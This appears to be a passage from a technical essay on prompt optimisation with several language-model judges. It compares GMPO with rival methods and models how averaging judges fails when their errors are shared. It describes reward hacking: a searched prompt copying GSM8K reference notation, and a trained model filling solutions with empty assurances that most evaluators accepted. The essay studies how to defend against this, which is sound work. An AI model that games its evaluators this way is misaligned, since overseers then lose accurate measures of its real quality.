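GMPO's prompts transferred well to two new models. They beat the step-by-step instruction by 4.9 points on the original target, 4.6 on gpt-4.1-nano and 3.3 on Qwen2.5-7B, and did better in all seven categories on both new models. OPRO and TextGrad each did worse than the step-by-step instruction on one of the new models.

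But these results don't show that using extra judges made the difference. The transfer comparison leaves out PMPO, the closest single-judge rival, and GMPO's own one-judge version. Much of the effect may come from Claude, since many of its prompts spell out a procedure that would help any capable model, such as keeping a stack of unclosed brackets. The new models are also related to the judges. Qwen2.5-7B is a smaller version of one judge, and OpenAI made both gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-oss-20B.

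GMPO's final prompt for the GSM8K word problems suggests that using three judges doesn't prevent a search from exploiting style. It includes instructions to write calculations in the form "<<5+8=13>>" and to put the final number after four hash signs. GSM8K's reference solutions use the same notation, and Claude had seen examples of them. These instructions should make the references more predictable to any judge, so averaging can't remove the advantage. The prompt scored 94.09%, against 93.93% for PMPO's, a difference of about two questions out of 1,319.

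### How much averaging can help

The earlier model of selection gives an idea of the possible benefit. In that model, each of 100 candidates has a true gain and a judge's error, both with a standard deviation of 1. With $M$ judges whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the average error has a variance of

$$v = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}$$

and the winning prompt has an expected true gain of $2.51/\sqrt{1+v}$.

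| Judges | Correlation of errors | Winner's true gain | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.17 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.94 | 1.29 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 2.05 | 1.02 |

Averaging three judges raises the true gain by 23% over a single judge if their errors are independent, but by only 10% if the errors correlate at 0.5. With correlated errors, adding more judges helps little because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

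Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a related result for training a language model on an imperfect reward. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. If $q$ is an answer's true quality and $m$ its measured score, the best possible training on $m$ changes average true quality by

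$$\mathrm{Cov}(q, w), \qquad w = \frac{e^{m/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{m/\lambda}]}$$

Both the covariance and the average are over the original model's answers. The weight $w$ of an answer is how often the trained model gives it divided by how often the original model did. As $\lambda$ gets smaller, the weight concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. If those answers are poor, the covariance is negative and quality falls.

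Averaging $n$ reward models shrinks independent, zero-mean errors in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. As $n$ grows, the trained model approaches the one that training on true quality would produce. An error $b$ that all the reward models share stays in the average and multiplies the answer's unnormalised weight by $e^{b/\lambda}$. With $b = 1$, that factor is 7.4 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 54.6 at $\lambda = 0.25$, so stronger optimisation (a smaller $\lambda$) magnifies a shared error more.

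### When the judges share an error

The image-safety tests by Weng and colleagues contain an example of a shared error. Wording C3 had the lowest loss on both Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, although it ranked images worse than chance on both. Choosing the prompt with the lowest weighted average of the two losses therefore gives C3, whatever the weights and whether or not the losses are standardised. Choosing the prompt with the lowest worst-case loss also gives C3, because its higher loss, on Gemma, is still below every other wording's loss on that model.

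A search selects the most extreme candidate, so two judges can disagree about most prompts and still share an error on the one it selects. A developer would probably have considered these two models suitably diverse, because they come from different companies and their losses over the 15 wordings have a correlation of −0.27 (calculated from the published figures).

A third, equally weighted judge could have prevented the choice of C3, but only by placing it about two standard deviations behind the runner-up, B1. After standardising over the 15 wordings, C3 averages −1.53 on the two models and B1 averages −0.54. Weng and colleagues publish the loss of every wording only for these two models, so readers can't check which of the other five would have changed the result.

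Research on reward models has also found shared errors. Coste and colleagues argued in 2023 that ensembles of reward models effectively reduce reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used human preferences instead of synthetic labels, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but that several hacks persisted because the reward models made similar mistakes.

Rentschler and Roberts observed the same problem with language models as evaluators. They trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K and rewarded it according to the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. When the model evaluated itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching training on the true answers. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion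 is that this is the correct answer".

They then averaged the log probabilities from four evaluators: the Qwen model itself and fixed Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the model found empty reasoning that most evaluators accepted. This is only indirect evidence about prompts, because the evaluators graded written solutions and training can change a model's behaviour more gradually and thoroughly than a search over wordings can. But it shows that models from four developers can share a weakness that optimisation finds.

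Another option is to require a prompt to satisfy the harshest judge, but Elganayni and colleagues got only a small improvement from this on law exams. They attribute the small gain to conflicting feedback, since the judges penalised opposite kinds of error.

### Changing what the search measures

Each remedy has a different cost and leaves a different weakness:

| Selection rule | Extra cost | Main remaining weakness |
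|---|---|---|
| Average loss of three judges | Two more models score every candidate | Errors that the judges share |
| Recalibrated loss | Fitting, but no extra model runs | Style, and noise with few examples |
| Margin over wrong answers | Suitable wrong answers and about twice the scoring | Confidence, and quirks of the wrong answers |
| Loss first, checked answers last | Written answers for a shortlist | Good prompts that miss the shortlist |

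The compute needed for extra judges is easy to underestimate. Zhao and colleagues report that a GMPO search used 0.11 million tokens in total, including the scoring. If three judges score 90 rewrites on 50 examples, they make 13,500 passes, and that total would allow only about eight tokens per pass. The prompts alone are much longer than that, so the figure probably excludes most of the scoring.

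The search can recalibrate the judge's probabilities for each candidate prompt before comparing losses, which is how Weng and colleagues avoided C3. With several judges, the program should fit a separate recalibration function for each judge and prompt before averaging, because one function can't correct different patterns of miscalibration.

This suits tasks with a fixed set of answers. For a worked solution, the program could fit a temperature to the predictions for each token, but stylistic tokens would dominate the fit, and the style prompt would keep its advantage.

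**Margin over wrong answers.** To reduce the effect of style, the search can reward the difference between the losses on wrong and right answers written in the same way. GMPO's objective for AlpacaEval does this only in part. With $\ell^+$ as the average loss per token on the preferred answer and $\ell^-$ on the rejected one, it minimises

$$\ell^+ + \log\left(1 + e^{-(\ell^- - \ell^+)}\right)$$

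The first term still rewards style. In the earlier example of matched wrong answers, the optimised prompt shrank the margin, yet GMPO's objective would improve from 1.244 to 1.099. This is because the first term falls by 0.15 and the second rises by only 0.005.

Dropping the first term solves this but, as with PMPO's pairwise loss, the search can then select a prompt that makes right answers less probable. The search could prevent that by rejecting prompts that raise the loss on right answers.

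A margin also doesn't correct overconfidence. With only two possible answers, the probabilities add up to 1, and PMPO's pairwise loss becomes $-\log\frac{p^+}{p^+ + p^-} = -\log p^+$. This is the ordinary loss, so minimising the pairwise loss would also select C3.

A search can also keep several scores separate when it asks for rewrites. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, new prompts improved results on 120 held-out tasks when the optimiser received feedback on each dimension of quality. When the optimiser received only a combined score, the new prompts did worse than the original. These results are averages of only two runs per setting, scored by grading judges. A search with several likelihood judges could similarly show the prompt writer where the judges disagree, which GMPO's average hides.

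The search can use the loss to shortlist prompts, then choose among them by grading the target model's answers. Testing ten prompts on 200 questions requires the model to write 2,000 answers, while testing all 240 rewrites from a full PMPO run would require 48,000.

Shortlisting the three wordings with the lowest loss and then choosing the most accurate would have been enough to avoid C3. On Qwen, the shortlist would be C3, B1 and B3, with error rates of 58.7%, 27.7% and 31.0%. The choice would be B1, which had the lowest error rate of all 15 wordings. On Gemma, the shortlist would be C3, B4 and A2, and the choice would be B4, with an error rate of 28.8%. That shortlist would have missed the most accurate wording, B2, which had an error rate of 26.6% but ranked 13th on loss.

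In the selection model, using one judge to shortlist ten of 100 candidates and then picking the truly best of the ten gives a true gain of about 2.4, more than using three independent judges does. If the final check is as noisy as the judge and the program relies on it alone, the gain drops to about 1.9. A check on 50 questions could easily be that noisy when the prompts differ by only a few percentage points.

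A few known answers can also help during optimisation. Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer into the evaluator's instructions for 10% of the training questions, and accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it declined slightly but did not collapse. Nobody appears to have tried this in a prompt search, where 1% of 50 examples would be less than one question.
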